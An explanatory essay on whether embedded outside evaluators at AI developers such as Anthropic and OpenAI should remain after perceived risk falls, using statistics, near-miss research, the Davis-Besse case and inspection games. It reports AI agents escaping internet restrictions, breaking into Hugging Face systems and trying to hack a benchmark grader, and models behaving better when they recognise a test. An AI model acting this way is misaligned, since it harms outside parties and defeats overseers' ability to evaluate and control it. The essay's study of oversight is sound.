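# Why outside oversight of AI developers might continue after the perceived risk has fallen

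## Outside oversight within AI companies, and what a fall in perceived risk means

External oversight of an AI developer is scrutiny of the company by people it does not employ, such as auditors, regulators, inspectors or independent evaluators. Until recently, most of them worked off-site. They gave a model questions and tasks through remote access and reported how it behaved. In 2026 a handful of evaluators began working inside two leading developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), where they have desks and can see internal systems. They are there because the risk looks high. Nobody has yet had to decide whether they should stay once it looks low, but companies, evaluators and legislators are already settling terms that will largely determine the answer.

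Outsiders who can only test a model remotely miss a good deal. Developers now use their own models internally as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the resulting risks depend on how a company monitors those agents and what it permits them to do. An outsider who sees only the model can judge neither. Tests also provide limited evidence about the model itself. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is hard to learn much about a model's behaviour beyond the specific settings of the test.

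### Who can be inside, and when

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works within an AI company, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues use parity with an employee who does similar risk assessments as the benchmark. The work is fairly open-ended, so an evaluator who notices something odd in an agent's logs can ask an engineer about it. An auditor usually has the narrower task of reporting whether the company's practices match a written standard. A government inspector may do either job, but works for the state and has a legal right to enter. Inspectors already work onsite in industries including nuclear power, banking and meat production.

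Whether outside overseers have access by agreement or by statute matters more than their job titles. The evaluators who entered Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 did so by agreement with the company. Such access ends when the agreement expires or the company no longer wants it, whereas access required by statute continues until a legislature changes the statute or stops paying for inspectors.

Any of them can come once, at regular intervals, or after something has gone wrong, or they can stay. Standing oversight means they stay, with no fixed end. The choice matters mainly once people are less worried. An investigation triggered by an incident won't happen in a quiet year. An annual audit happens whether or not anyone is worried. Visits at the developer's discretion, which much of the industry's published language provides for, will presumably depend on how much danger the developer sees. As Charnock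 and colleagues note, the safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for them "when available and feasible". A company that saw little danger could follow such a policy without inviting any outside evaluators.

### The first two visits

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment, a small pilot, in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming, or deliberately attacking, part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

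The second visit followed an accident in July 2026, when agents in an internal OpenAI test got round the restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Amodei runs a direct competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his account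 somewhat, though he also wrote that similar, milder incidents had happened at his own company.

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents had done. Three researchers came, at first for two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Charnock and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far too much material for three people, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The visits produced a useful public account of the incident, but they could not reveal much about how OpenAI runs its agents in an ordinary week.

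### Pledges in September, contracts in November

In his essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models) give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of evaluators based inside the company rather than visiting it. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever the other companies did. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model does what its developers intend. They would look at training as well as finished models. Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulatory supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

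Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by pledging employee-like access for independent evaluators. People often describe this as matching the pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, which it did on access but less clearly on duration. Charnock and colleagues say both men committed to hosting embedded assessments, but they mention an "ongoing arrangement" only for Anthropic's chief executive.

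At the end of the month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR read it as a signal that no government regulation was coming for now. On its face, the quoted phrase would cover both a resident team of specialists and a consultant who comes once.

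Anthropic moved first, naming Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September. Tom's Guide reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already did other business together. These ties are among several points of dispute over how independent such evaluators are. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access.

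Most details of the METR arrangement come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR is in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing, and other evaluators get less access. Evaluators in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Within three weeks of the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration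 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's turn came on 16 November, with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
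- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI itself uses to judge alignment.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

This was less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce made the same point in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noted that OpenAI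 did so without mentioning Altman's pledge. He welcomed the choice of evaluators, thought the company seemed to be walking back the pledge, and hoped the pilot would lead to something fuller.

The most recent news suggests the opposite. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a minor outlet, so the story deserves some caution. If it is accurate, OpenAI began narrowing the assignment within about three weeks of the announcement, while public attention was intense.

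Legal duties also exist, but they are more limited. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with one section of the act. Among other things, that section requires them to publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Charnock and colleagues cite both as examples of third-party scrutiny in regulation. Neither provision, as they quote it, requires outsiders to work inside the company.

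### Who would still be there

Set side by side, the arrangements differ most in how long they last.

| Arrangement | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | "Ongoing", from October 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce |
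| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run; a further assessment has preliminary agreement | Mowshowitz |
| Third-party audit in Illinois | Every year | Charnock and colleagues |

Suppose worry about AI has faded by 2029. The Transluce pilot will have ended in January 2027, and Apollo's four months, counted from the November announcement, in March 2027. METR will have finished its work on a training run from 2026. Unless OpenAI had signed new agreements, the November ones would no longer place any outsider there. METR's team would still be at Anthropic if both organisations still wanted it there. The only outsider certain to come, as long as Illinois kept its law, would be an auditor checking compliance with it, who might never sit with an engineer or read an agent's logs.

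OpenAI calls the short contracts a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company expects further embedded engagements in the longer term, so it would be unfair to read the contracts as a plan to get rid of the evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, although they have not finalised the details. It is also reasonable to begin with a pilot, because neither side has done this before and a short term makes it easy for an evaluator to leave an arrangement that is not working.

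Still, when a four-month contract runs out, somebody must argue for another one, find the staff and negotiate access again, and how hard anyone pushes will depend on how frightened people are at the time. With an ongoing arrangement, whoever wants the evaluators gone has to make the case. That is a real advantage of Anthropic's promise over OpenAI's contracts, but a smaller one than the word "ongoing" suggests. Amodei made the commitment unilaterally and voluntarily, and the sentence that sets it out gives no end date or minimum term, so a later management could drop it without breaking any law.

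Legislation could close that gap. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its five elements include embedded evaluators, risk assessment, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. So far it is only an outline in an essay by the head of one company.

### Hazard and perceived risk

Outside oversight has three main justifications after the perceived risk has fallen: deterrence, reassurance and verification. Deterrence means preventing a breach by making detection likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to discourage it. Reassurance means giving rivals, governments and the public credible grounds to believe that a developer is behaving as it says. Verification means using independent evidence to check whether a claim is true or a commitment has been kept. How well each justification holds up in a calm period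 depends on which of two quantities has fallen, so the two need separate names.

The hazard is the chance of serious harm in a given period without outside oversight. Perceived risk is how likely and how serious decision-makers or the public believe that harm to be. Perceived risk can change a lot while the hazard stays the same.

The Hugging Face breach shows how perceived risk can change without a similar change in the hazard. Charnock and colleagues trace incidents of this kind to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment that no outsider had meaningfully examined. The weaknesses were there the week before the attack, with the same agents and much the same chance of an escape, but there were no headlines. Alarm rose sharply when the breach became public, though the hazard had hardly changed in those few days. If OpenAI began fixing the weaknesses at once, the hazard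 may even have fallen while perceived risk was rising. Perceived risk could also fall as the hazard grows, for example if a developer goes two years without a public incident while training stronger models behind the same containment.

The words "if nobody outside were watching" also matter in that definition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer left to itself has a ten per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and that embedded evaluators, by finding holes as METR did in March, bring this down to four per cent. The company's record will reflect a risk of about four per cent, but the hazard is still ten, and the risk would return to that level, perhaps slowly, if the evaluators left. A good record under oversight is therefore poor evidence that oversight has become unnecessary. The definition can also support the case for leaving. If better engineering brought the hazard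 itself down to one per cent, outsiders could remove at most one percentage point of annual risk, and the money, staff time and exposed secrets involved would be much harder to justify.

As of December 2026, perceived risk has not fallen. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reported. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, has an open inquiry into the AI laboratories as a group. Amodei, whose company sells the technology, called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". The people now negotiating access, contract lengths and draft laws are therefore doing so while alarmed.

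## What a quiet period shows about risk

Alarm about AI will probably fade at some point, most likely because time passes without another serious incident. Some people will then say that the danger was exaggerated, and others that the companies have dealt with it. Either group could be right, but a quiet period has three possible explanations, and only one of them is that the hazard has fallen.

A quiet period may mean that the hazard has fallen, perhaps because a developer rebuilt its containment or stopped running the kind of agent that caused trouble. Oversight may instead be suppressing the hazard, because evaluators find weaknesses before an agent exploits them and staff take more care when an outsider can read the logs. Or harm may still be happening where nobody sees it. A newspaper reader can't tell these cases apart, but they call for different decisions. If the hazard has fallen,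 outsiders have less to do. If oversight is suppressing it, incidents will return after the outsiders leave. If harm is going unseen, the developer needs more scrutiny than it has.

### Telling the explanations apart

A real fall in the hazard should have a cause that people can identify and test. It should also show up in minor failures, which are far more common than serious ones, so a trend appears in them much sooner. If someone as skilled as METR's red-teamer spent another three weeks on Anthropic's monitoring system in 2029 and found almost nothing, that would be much better evidence of lower risk than three years without news of a serious failure.

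Suppression is harder to detect. If evaluators keep reporting faults that the company had missed, they are clearly helping to reduce risk. If they report nothing, the company may be safe, or its staff may be careful because evaluators are present. More searching won't show which is true, but varying the scrutiny might. For example, evaluators could be withdrawn from a few low-stakes projects chosen at random and the results compared, much as researchers in other fields have run experiments on inspection.

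To judge whether harm is going unseen, an evaluator can plant harmless imitation incidents in a developer's logs and count how many the monitoring catches. A lack of reported incidents is useful evidence that none occurred if the monitoring catches nine in ten, but very weak evidence if it catches two in ten. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face breach had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, so when nobody has found harm, it can easily be because nobody competent has looked.

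These explanations can all be partly true at the same company. For example, better containment may have halved the hazard, while evaluators catch most of the remaining problems and miss the rest.

### How little a run of zeros rules out

Doctors have a rule for estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen, which a surgeon may need when advising a patient about a new operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains that after n operations without the complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30.

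The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events in n periods, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the periods are independent and the event has probability p in each. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Three years is only twelve quarters, too few for the shortcut of dividing three by the number of quiet quarters to be accurate. The shortcut puts the 95% upper bound on the risk of a serious incident at 25% a quarter, while the exact formula gives 22%. A developer with a 22% chance of a serious incident each quarter, or about 63% a year, would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through three years without one. Lowering the bound to 1% a quarter would take 299 quiet quarters, or almost 75 years.

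The 22% is an upper bound. It shows only that three quiet years can't rule out a hazard most people would find frightening, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises this use of the rule of three because a 95% bound is deliberately pessimistic, and multiplying several such bounds together produces more pessimism than intended. A best estimate would be lower, though how much lower depends on the observer's starting assumptions. An observer who initially thought every rate between 0% and 100% equally likely would estimate about 7% a quarter after twelve quiet quarters. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point for people who claim no prior knowledge, gives about 4%.

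The formula overstates how much a quiet period shows, because it assumes the same probability in every quarter. AI developers keep replacing their models and giving them more to do. A quiet quarter in 2027 would be evidence about the agents of 2027, and by 2029 the company would be running different ones. Perhaps only two or three of the twelve quarters are evidence about the current system.

A long quiet period is likely even when the danger is real. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a quarter, or about 4% a year, there would be an 89% chance of getting through three years without one. Hardly anybody would accept a 4% annual chance of catastrophe, but most people living with that risk for three years would see nothing to worry them.

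### The same silence, watched and unwatched

How much a quiet record shows about risk also depends on whether anyone was watching. In an invented example, a developer is either low-hazard or high-hazard, and an observer initially considers each equally likely. A low-hazard developer has a 1% chance of an incident per quarter, with or without outside evaluators. A high-hazard developer has a 20% chance without evaluators and a 2% chance when they are there to catch problems. Eight quarters then pass without an incident.

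Bayes' rule reweights each possibility by how likely it made the observed outcome. A low-hazard developer had a 0.99⁸ = 0.923 chance of eight quiet quarters, and an unwatched high-hazard developer had a 0.8⁸ = 0.168 chance. The probability that an unwatched developer is high-hazard therefore falls to 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.923), or about 15%. With evaluators present, a high-hazard developer had a 0.98⁸ = 0.851 chance of staying quiet, so the probability that a watched developer is high-hazard is 0.851 / (0.851 + 0.923), or about 48%.

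After two quiet years under observation, the observer's estimate that the developer is high-hazard has fallen only from 50% to 48%. The record is nearly worthless as evidence because a high-hazard developer has a 2% chance of an incident each quarter while watched, and a safe one has a 1% chance. On these numbers, the observer would need 42 quiet years with oversight to learn as much as from two quiet years without it.

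The forecast for the next quarter matters more to a decision about leaving, and it depends on what would happen with nobody watching:

| What the observer has seen | Probability of high hazard | Chance of an incident next quarter if nobody watches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 10.5% |
| Eight quiet quarters, nobody watching | 15% | 3.9% |
| Eight quiet quarters, evaluators watching | 48% | 10.1% |
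| Eight quiet quarters, nobody watching, and only a quarter of incidents come to light | 40% | 8.7% |

The last row accounts for incidents that stay hidden. A quiet period without outside oversight is informative only if an incident would have become public anyway. Some incidents would, such as a break-in at another company, but an agent quietly disabling part of its own monitoring might not become public. If three in four incidents stay hidden, most of the reassurance from a quiet period disappears.

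These results depend on the made-up inputs, especially how well the evaluators do their job. If they only halved the high-hazard rate, from 20% to 10%, eight quiet quarters would bring the probability of high hazard down to 32%. The better an oversight programme works, the less its clean record shows about whether it is still needed, which is awkward for anyone defending it. But removing the evaluators to find out would be risky, because in the example a high-hazard developer left alone for two years has an 83% chance of at least one incident.

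### Direct evidence

A developer could fairly object that its safety can be judged by more than the number of quarters without an incident. Engineers can test a safeguard. A company can also remove a capability, for example by no longer giving agents access to the internet, and evaluators can check that the access is gone. Such evidence can justify a much lower estimate of risk than the incident record alone, so outside evaluation may sometimes reasonably end after a quiet period.

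The objection has support in statistics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* compares the rule of three with Bayesian estimates and recommends putting all the available information into the prior, the estimate held before counting events. It argues that deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". The 50% starting point in the example assumed that the observer knew nothing about the developer's engineering, whereas an embedded evaluator would know a good deal about it.

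Suppose evaluators attack the developer's containment and fail to get through. If a low-hazard developer would pass this test 90% of the time and a high-hazard one 20% of the time, one pass lowers the probability that the watched developer is high-hazard from 48% to 17%. That is nearly as large a drop as two quiet years without oversight would have produced, and the test might take only a few weeks. Passing a second, genuinely different test would lower the probability below 5%.

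The gain depends on the test being hard for a dangerous system to pass. AI models, unlike reactors or surgical operations, can increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 2025 and 2026 researchers saw models write, in their reasoning before answering, that a scenario looked like a test, and models sometimes behaved better when they had noticed. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam said that models are now so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. If recognising the test let a high-hazard developer's system pass 70% of the time instead of 20%, the same pass would lower the probability only from 48% to 42%.

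Testing remains useful. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at a task, they aren't doing so to pursue some goal far beyond it. But a good result on a test that the model may have recognised probably overstates how safe the model is in ordinary use, so an evaluator should give it less weight. Evaluators inside a company have some advantage because they can also read the logs of ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise.

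A short test that finds no serious problems is weaker evidence of low risk than a longer test that finds none. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release, and that it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. A reader who sees only "no serious problems found" can't tell how long the evaluators had.

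### Near-misses

Close calls should be some of the most useful evidence in a quiet period, because they are more frequent than disasters and reveal how one might happen. Psychologists have found that people often take them as reassurance instead. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) call a good outcome that depended on chance a near-miss. For example, a hurricane might weaken just before it reaches a city. The city was no better defended than it would have been in a direct hit, but its residents now remember a hurricane that did them no harm.

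The research began with organisations, when Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that managers count near-misses as successes and so feel safer afterwards. They distinguished the risk people feel from the risk people would calculate from the statistics, which is similar to distinguishing perceived risk from hazard. In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Both students and NASA staff rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, although the near-miss manager had avoided failure only by luck.

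In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants data on how often failures occurred, and gave only one group an additional paragraph describing near-misses. Participants who had read about near-misses were more likely to choose the riskier option because it felt less risky to them.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, presented people with a hurricane threat and varied what they knew about earlier storms. Some learned of a near-miss that had done no damage, some learned of a near-miss with vivid bad consequences, and some learned nothing. Those who knew of the harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than either of the other groups. Their general appetite for risk was the same, but they were more optimistic, and that accounted for the difference in behavior.

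Near-misses don't always have this effect. Tinsley and colleagues used scenarios about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm, and found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near-miss. Those who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger next time, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more inclined to act. The facts of a near-miss often support both interpretations.

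These studies mostly asked participants to make choices in imagined situations, where they lost nothing by being wrong, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a company with safety engineers. A near-miss should also sometimes reassure people. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a barrier stops it, the barrier has passed a test, whereas if the agent gets out and happens to do nothing harmful, the barrier has failed. An incident report therefore needs to record what stopped the harm, which a count of harmful incidents leaves out.

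The Hugging Face breach did little damage, and in 2026 most people took it as a narrow escape. By 2029, an executive who wants the evaluators to leave could cite the same facts as proof that even a bad incident was manageable.

### Davis-Besse

In one well-documented case from the American nuclear industry, a good record concealed a serious problem. In March 2002 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of its reactor vessel, the steel container around the core. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded the lid. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the cavity went through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel, and workers found it by chance while repairing a crack. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressurised water. The lining was not designed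 to hold that pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by the auditing arm of Congress, asked why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had missed the corrosion for at least four years. The NRC wasn't absent. Two of its inspectors worked at the plant permanently, and signs of trouble were all around them:

- The rate of unexplained leakage was about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998. After a repair in 1999 it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, well above the old level but under the legal limit of one gallon.
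- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998. They cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 because boric acid kept building up, and the operator came to treat this as routine maintenance.
- Boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and the filters also picked up rust.
- In 2000 an employee of the operator, by his own account, showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector didn't remember them, and told GAO that he wouldn't have thought them significant at the time anyway.

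Throughout these years the NRC rated the operator, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. After the agency introduced colour-coded ratings in 2000, Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best colour, until the cavity was discovered. GAO found that the good rating reduced scrutiny. Regional managers spent substantially less time on plants they thought were doing well and sent their staff to plants with known problems. For long stretches the region had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse. Under the new system, inspection reports also left out anything the agency considered minor, so the leakage no longer appeared in them even though it continued.

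The good record was partly a product of reduced inspection, because fewer inspections found fewer problems, which kept the rating high and the inspections few. A regulator with too few inspectors should send them where the trouble is, but it goes wrong if it assumes that finding few problems means few exist. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* recounts that in 1993 companies and the NRC had already judged severe corrosion of this kind unlikely, because they expected somebody to notice the leaks first.

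Direct evidence from another plant finally exposed the problem. In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks in the same kind of tube. The NRC then asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its refuelling shutdown at the end of March, and they agreed on mid-February. The NRC later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the lid could have lasted another two to thirteen months.

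The NRC disputed parts of this account, saying that GAO's report was not balanced and that a regulator has to rely heavily on the companies it regulates for complete and accurate information. That reliance is a reasonable defence of individual inspectors, but it also means a regulator's good opinion of a company may rest on little independent evidence.

Davis-Besse only partly supports the argument for keeping inspectors in place. Permanent inspectors were there the whole time, but they lacked the knowledge to recognise what they were seeing, assumed the company would deal with it, and didn't pass it on to specialists who might have understood it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company could likewise get used to seeing the same odd log entry every week. A single case also can't show how often good records are misleading. The United States had 104 licensed commercial reactors at the time,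 and presumably most of those with good ratings deserved them.

### The attention cycle

Inspectors and managers misread quiet because of what they see at work, but the public and politicians may stop paying attention for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle and argued that the American public's sense of crisis mostly reflects a cycle of rising interest and growing boredom, rather than changes in real conditions.

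The cycle Downs described starts with a bad situation that worries some experts but hardly anyone else. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become confident that they can solve the problem quickly. After a while they learn what a solution would require, including what they would have to give up themselves. They become discouraged or bored and lose interest, and another issue replaces this one. Finally the problem gets less attention, with occasional revivals of interest, though it is often still largely unresolved.

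AI policy since 2023 looks much like this. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other governments signed a declaration warning of possibly catastrophic harm from AI. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The incidents of 2026 followed, along with the pledges, the White House accord and the lawsuit in California.

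Attention to AI risk fell between the Bletchley and Paris summits, although nobody had shown that the hazard was lower. In those fifteen months, developers had released considerably more capable models and started to turn them into agents. But governments were thinking harder about the drawbacks of caution, especially the risk of losing ground to other countries, much as Downs would have predicted for the third stage of his issue-attention cycle.

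Downs's cycle fits poorly in other ways. He was writing about the mass public, while summits mainly reveal what governments and companies care about. No disaster preceded Bletchley, where the alarm came largely from the abilities of new chatbots and warnings by researchers. The alarm of 2026 followed real break-ins by AI agents, so the cycle alone can't explain it. Two peaks and a trough are also a weak test, since nearly any issue that rises and falls can be made to fit five loosely timed stages.

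Downs's account of which problems are likely to fade from public attention is more useful for prediction. These problems harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting, or no longer are. AI risk already meets the first two conditions reasonably well, at least until something goes badly wrong. Few people have suffered directly from a runaway agent, while a great many use AI and some have become very rich from it. Excitement has kept the issue in public view in 2026, but an evaluator's repeated uneventful reports probably won't make news the way a swarm of agents breaking into another company does.

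Oversight can continue after public attention fades. Downs noted that institutions founded during the alarm almost always survive it, and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which outlasted public interest in the American government's "War on Poverty". Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea using 2,071 cases in which the US federal government founded, replaced or abolished an agency between 1933 and 1982. In most fields, activity peaked in one decade and then declined, but stayed above its earlier level. In welfare, for instance, there were between 7 and 11 changes a decade before the 1960s, 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s. Across the fields with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards than before.

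That measures reorganisation, and an agency can be reorganised many times while achieving very little. Some of the rise may also reflect the general growth of government. Still, it suggests that organisations created in response to alarm can outlast it when they have their own laws, budgets and employees. Britain's institute survived the removal of "safety" from its name. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there only with the companies' consent, so the history of federal agencies gives little reason to expect them to last as long.

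## Presence as a deterrent

The simplest reason to keep outsiders inside an AI company through a quiet period is that people take fewer liberties when somebody might catch them. If the evaluators are part of the reason for the quiet, sending them away would bring some of the trouble back. The argument has four premises:

- A developer can gain by skipping a safeguard. It might release a model before evaluators have finished testing it, or give its agents more access to the internet than its own policy allows.
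- The people who make such decisions consider how likely somebody is to find out.
- Detection costs the developer something.
- Detection becomes less likely once the outsiders have gone.

This argument applies even to people without bad intentions. It only requires that a manager with a launch date and a close rival be a little more tempted to take a shortcut when nobody from outside will see it. But it doesn't establish how much scrutiny is enough, or whether scrutiny can stop once developers are behaving well. Economists have a simple model for both questions.

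### The inspection game

In an inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to inspect and another party chooses whether to comply. Suppose a developer gains g from an undetected breach, takes a net loss of F from a detected one, and gains nothing by complying. If the chance of getting caught is p, the average value of a breach is (1 − p)g − pF. That is positive whenever p is below g/(g + F), so a developer that cares only about this value will breach below that threshold and comply above it.

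With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Other values give very different answers:

| Gain from a breach (g) | Penalty if caught (F) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 | 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

The threshold depends on the temptation and the penalty, not on how many breaches inspectors found last year, so ten clean inspections in a row are not in themselves a reason to inspect less. A calm period may even call for more inspection. If most of the penalty is bad publicity, the penalty will shrink as the public loses interest, and a fall from 40 to 10 would raise the threshold from 20% to 50%. But if safeguards had become so cheap that skipping them saved almost nothing, a much lower inspection rate would be enough.

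Inspectors can visit a site and still miss a breach. An inspector who recognises only half the breaches they look at has to examine 40% of cases to catch 20%. Two inspectors worked permanently at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, so inspection was certain, but for years they had almost no chance of detecting the acid that was eating through the reactor lid.

### Inspectors with nothing to find

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and catching a breach is worth 10. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 10%. If the developer always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, and the developer would start breaching. Constant breaches would lead the inspector to inspect every time, and the developer would stop. In the only equilibrium, the developer breaches 10% of the time and the inspector inspects 20% of the time, and neither can do better by changing.

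A stiffer penalty doesn't reduce breaches in this version of the game. If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, inspecting 10% of the time is enough to make the developer indifferent, so the inspector comes half as often. The developer still breaches 10% of the time, because that figure depends on the inspector's costs and rewards. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe the same trade-off, with nearly identical arithmetic, in training AI systems, where one model answers questions and another decides which answers to check. Heavier penalties discourage bad answers, but they also weaken the auditing model's incentive to audit. The paper adds that gradual adjustment won't generally bring the two models to the equilibrium, and that whoever sets the rewards may have to keep changing them.

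Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, prove the stronger result that full compliance can't last in their model, where a regulator faces a long series of firms, gains from convicting them, and decides afresh each time whether an inspection is worth the money. If every firm were sure to comply for the next five periods, the regulator would pay for an inspection in the fifth and catch nobody. Firms see convictions but not inspections, so the regulator could skip that inspection without their noticing, and it would. The same reasoning then applies to the fourth period, and so on back to the present, so the regulator can't keep firms fully compliant.

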